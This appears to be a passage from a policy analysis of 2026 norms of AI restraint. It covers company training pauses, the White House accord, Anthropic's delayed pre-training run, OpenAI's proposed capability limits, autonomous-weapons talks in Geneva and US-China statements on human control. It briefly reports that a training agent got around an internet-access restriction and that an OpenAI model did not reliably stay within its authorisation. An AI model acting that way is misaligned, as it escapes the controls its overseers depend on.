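Other critics doubt the companies' motives. Alberto mentions the view that Amodei's essay was a marketing ploy before Anthropic sold shares to the public, though he takes the worries at face value. A company can profit from a warning that is also true, so the motive is weak evidence about the danger. But it matters for predicting whether the company will keep its promise once caution hurts its business.

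People who want a full halt to AI development also criticise Amodei. He thinks a halt is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build AI first, he expects great benefits from it, and he believes it can be made safe. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. thezvi wants him to say whether he would still oppose a pause that every relevant country joined. If he would, China is not his main objection, and an international agreement would not change his mind. thezvi also says Amodei does not explain why he is confident that AI can be built safely, or that he would notice if it could not.

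### Pauses and releases in 2026

AI companies did hold back several times in 2026. They also released some of their most capable models in the same months.

| Date | Company | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI | Announced a two-week pause in one type of training |
| 31 August | Anthropic | Reported pausing its riskier training environments for several weeks |
| 1 September | Anthropic | Released Claude Fable 5.1 |
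| 3 September | OpenAI | Began releasing GPT-6 Astra |
| 22 September | Anthropic | Released Claude Opus 5.5 |
| By 25 September | OpenAI | Paused training of its most capable models |
| 30 September | Google | Announced Gemini 4 Argon, with restricted access |
| 30 November | Anthropic | Announced a delay to its next large training run |

The table does not include GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported in late September that OpenAI had shelved the model after internal tests in which it did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do.

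OpenAI's pauses are best explained as reactions to incidents. The August pause followed the attack on Hugging Face. The September pause came after an agent got around a restriction on internet access during training and used an outside chatbot. A company can pause after a failure without any norm against the technology, as a carmaker does when it finds faulty brakes. Attributing the pauses to a norm would require evidence that OpenAI would have paused even if nothing had gone wrong, and there is no such evidence.

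The decision about GPT-6.1 Astra also has an obvious commercial explanation. Few businesses want to buy an agent that ignores its instructions, and OpenAI still had GPT-6 Astra to sell. Fear of disgrace may have contributed, since another attack so soon after the last would have looked terrible. But customers' complaints, possible lawsuits and bad publicity were also reasons to make the same decision, so we can't tell from this case how much disapproval mattered.

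OpenAI said the September pause had a "real competitive cost" and complained that it did not know whether rivals followed comparable standards (NDTV Profit, *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, 2026). A company that could rely on a norm would not have this worry, because it would expect its rivals to pause in the same circumstances.

#### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and six technology companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to maintain internal controls, use outside auditors and make a board committee responsible for oversight. The Associated Press described the accord as a way for the companies to "self-police". Trump called it morally binding, but nobody can enforce it in court.

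The accord is soft law. It covers how the companies supervise themselves and doesn't restrict what they build. A company that ignored it might lose the goodwill of an administration that buys AI and controls chip exports. That could be expensive, but the penalty would depend more on the president's mood than on what the industry thinks is right. The accord could still matter, as the voluntary cybersecurity framework in Finnemore's example did, if customers and insurers start asking companies whether they follow it.

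### Two proposals on one day

On 30 November Anthropic announced that it was postponing pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a new model, from November to January. Of the decisions covered here, this one looks most like restraint without an incident. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the delay was for at least six weeks and that Amodei said no safety or security incident had prompted it. Anthropic wanted better protection for its model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, and better alignment with human values. It was also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work.

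Mathur's article also gives Amodei's reasons for calling six weeks substantial. The leading American companies are often only a few months apart, and Chinese models are generally six to twelve months behind American ones. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its nearest American rival, a six-week delay would use up nearly half of its lead. The same delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of the American lead over China. Either loss would matter, but a halt would require a far larger one.

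Anthropic had itself set the standard it was trying to meet, and nobody outside the company could have accused it of breaking a rule if it had gone ahead in November. Investors did not seem to object. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that the company's shares rose 8%. One day's rise proves little, but it is consistent with the idea that a reputation for caution is good for business. The work also had practical benefits, since Anthropic says it found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems.

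Another explanation is that Anthropic expects a law. In the essay that announced the delay, Amodei outlined legislation based on risk assessments, independent testing, embedded evaluators, limits on recursive self-improvement and control of the pace of progress. Mathur explains that under this proposal, regulators could block a model's release and even its training or use inside the company. If Congress adopted these requirements, a company that already met them would have an advantage over its rivals. Amodei presents Anthropic's voluntary steps as evidence that it believes in these principles, and that belief may well be sincere. But thezvi quotes him as saying that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

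Even the proposed law might be easy to evade. thezvi thinks a determined company could probably game any requirement for risk reports that legislators wrote, and says that Anthropic has already written one safety framework to satisfy a California law and kept another for its own use.

#### OpenAI's limit on superintelligence

A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. They argue that people should limit how capable superintelligence becomes compared with humans, because humans might lose control of a system they couldn't understand, even if it did exactly what its makers intended. The limits would rise as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. Before a model passed each threshold, its developer would have to show adequate safeguards.

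Altman and Brockman also wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future, and that every leading laboratory should be willing to say the same. Two years earlier, this would have been a surprising statement from a company trying to build superintelligence. It brings OpenAI closer to the people who signed the 2025 statement, who wanted superintelligence prohibited until scientists and the public agreed to lift the ban, but OpenAI wants to keep building under rising limits.

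OpenAI suggests basing the thresholds partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Suppose a model reads a passage of N words and gives the correct next word a probability of p₁, then p₂, and so on. Its perplexity is

**exp[−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N]**

If a model gives every correct word a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely words. Perplexity is appealing because it is a single number that tends to fall steadily as models become more capable.

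A limit based on perplexity would be much harder to check than the fourteen-day limit on embryos. A model's score depends on the text it is given and on how it divides words into pieces, and both differ between laboratories. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), drawing on TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that the figures are hard to compare and that perplexity misses improvements from methods such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has published its own scores over time, but they come from its internal code, and outsiders cannot verify them.

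InfoCom also notes that OpenAI left open how anyone would enforce the limits and what governments would do. A company that exceeded a limit would therefore lose only whatever standing it had gained by agreeing to it. Altman calls the proposal a high-level idea whose details will matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit.

By the end of 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies had become norm entrepreneurs for restraint. This is a real change since 2023 and resembles the biologists' letter of 1974, except that the biologists named specific experiments and stopped doing them. The AI companies agree that there should be a limit but have not yet said what it is, so the norm is still in the emergence stage of its life cycle.

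On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned against a "handover" of society to AI. VOA, the American state broadcaster, reports that Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, responded by calling for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Trump said that the United States opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI, but that people had to watch the technology carefully. In late 2026, companies had little reason to expect a federal ban soon.

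### Autonomous weapons

Campaigners have made more progress with governments on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person approving each attack. In 2013, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the treaty that includes the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, decided to discuss them. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, wants a new treaty to prohibit some of these weapons and restrict the rest. In December 2024, the UN General Assembly passed a resolution on the subject by 166 votes to three.

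The norm would have passed the tipping point long ago if only numbers mattered, since a third of all states is about 65. At the convention's review conference in Geneva in November 2026, nearly 100 of the 128 members wanted a legally binding treaty, according to The News' *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). Deen's *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (2026) reports that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had asked the delegates for "clear prohibitions and restrictions". But the convention works by consensus, so any one member can block a decision.

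*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold 2026) describes how the wording changed over the week. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that advocates for such rules.

| When | What the draft asked states to do |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" |
| Friday night | Negotiate an instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
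| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument that includes prohibitions and restrictions |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia objected even to the word "negotiate". The members will therefore continue to talk until 2028 about a document that may have no legal force. Julien Thoeni, the Swiss diplomat who chaired the conference, called this a "concrete result" that would help settle which weapons to ban and which to regulate. Max Tegmark complained that states had agreed only to keep talking for a fourteenth year.

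The opponents wanted different things. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, which retells a report in The Guardian, says that diplomats accused Russia of deliberate obstruction but thought the Americans were looking for wording that everyone could accept. Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey preferred an agreement without legal force. Some governments argued that the existing laws of war are enough. That argument has some merit, because those laws already forbid attacks on civilians with any weapon. But they depend on somebody making a judgement about each attack, and when a machine chooses its own targets, there may be nobody clearly responsible for a mistake.

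China and Iran, by contrast, said they would accept a new protocol. A country risks little by supporting a treaty that another country is certain to block, so their position in Geneva is weak evidence of what they would give up.

Autonomous weapons do not yet carry much stigma among the main military powers, which are building more of them. On 30 September the US Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, used a speech to announce plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, according to Frudd, whereas governments usually hide weapons they consider disgraceful.

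Supporters of a treaty could now negotiate among themselves outside the convention, as the countries that banned landmines and cluster munitions did. The resulting treaty would have clearer rules, but it would not include Russia and probably not the United States. The recent withdrawals from the landmine treaty also suggest that some members would reconsider if a neighbour used the weapons against them.

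### Human control of military AI

The United States and China have found it easier to agree that people should control the most important military decisions. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included the commitment in their published accounts of the meeting. It has no legal force and no inspectors. Outsiders can't tell whether it changed anything, because neither country was known to have given such a decision to a machine.

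Trump and Xi went further in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, at least according to the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. He told CNBC the next day that they had agreed humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes" (SI is the administration's term for AI). The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* also quotes two narrower versions from the same interview. In one, AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and in the other, no major military operation should begin without a person involved.

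A rule about every military decision would cover a drone choosing which vehicle to hit, but a rule about launching major operations would let a general order an offensive and leave the fighting to machines. An American and a Chinese official could sincerely endorse the same understanding with different versions of the rule in mind.

A written text might have settled this, but VOA reports that no written statement after the talks included the agreement. News' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026) reports that on the same trip Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin did issue a joint declaration that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Both sides put the narrow 2024 commitment in writing, but the broader 2026 one rests mainly on what Bessent and Trump told reporters. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails".

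During the same week in Geneva, the American delegation mentioned that Trump and Xi had discussed human control of autonomous weapons, but it hesitated to accept a binding treaty. An informal understanding can lead to law, as the early promises about gas eventually did. A government that does not want a law can also cite such an understanding instead. It is too early to tell which happened here.

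Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under pressure may come to rely on whatever a machine recommends unless somebody defines which decisions humans must make. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran, according to Antena 3. One officer approving them all would have had less than a minute and a half for each. Armies share this work among many people, but a person can be involved in a decision without having time to question it.

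Bessent said the understanding would not slow the development of AI. He said the United States was ahead in the race and had to stay ahead, and that keeping a person involved in major operations had "nothing to do with competition". The two leaders could agree, probably because neither has to give up a product or a weapon.

The two governments are also setting up a dialogue about AI. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that they plan to share testing methods and create a direct channel to warn each other of serious AI incidents. Neither measure forbids anything, but regular talks could come to require Chinese and American officials to explain their conduct to each other. So far, the understanding on human control is only an expectation between two leaders. There is no text for Trump's successor to uphold, and Congress has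 not passed the two bills that Senator Mark Kelly introduced in June to protect human judgement in the American armed forces.
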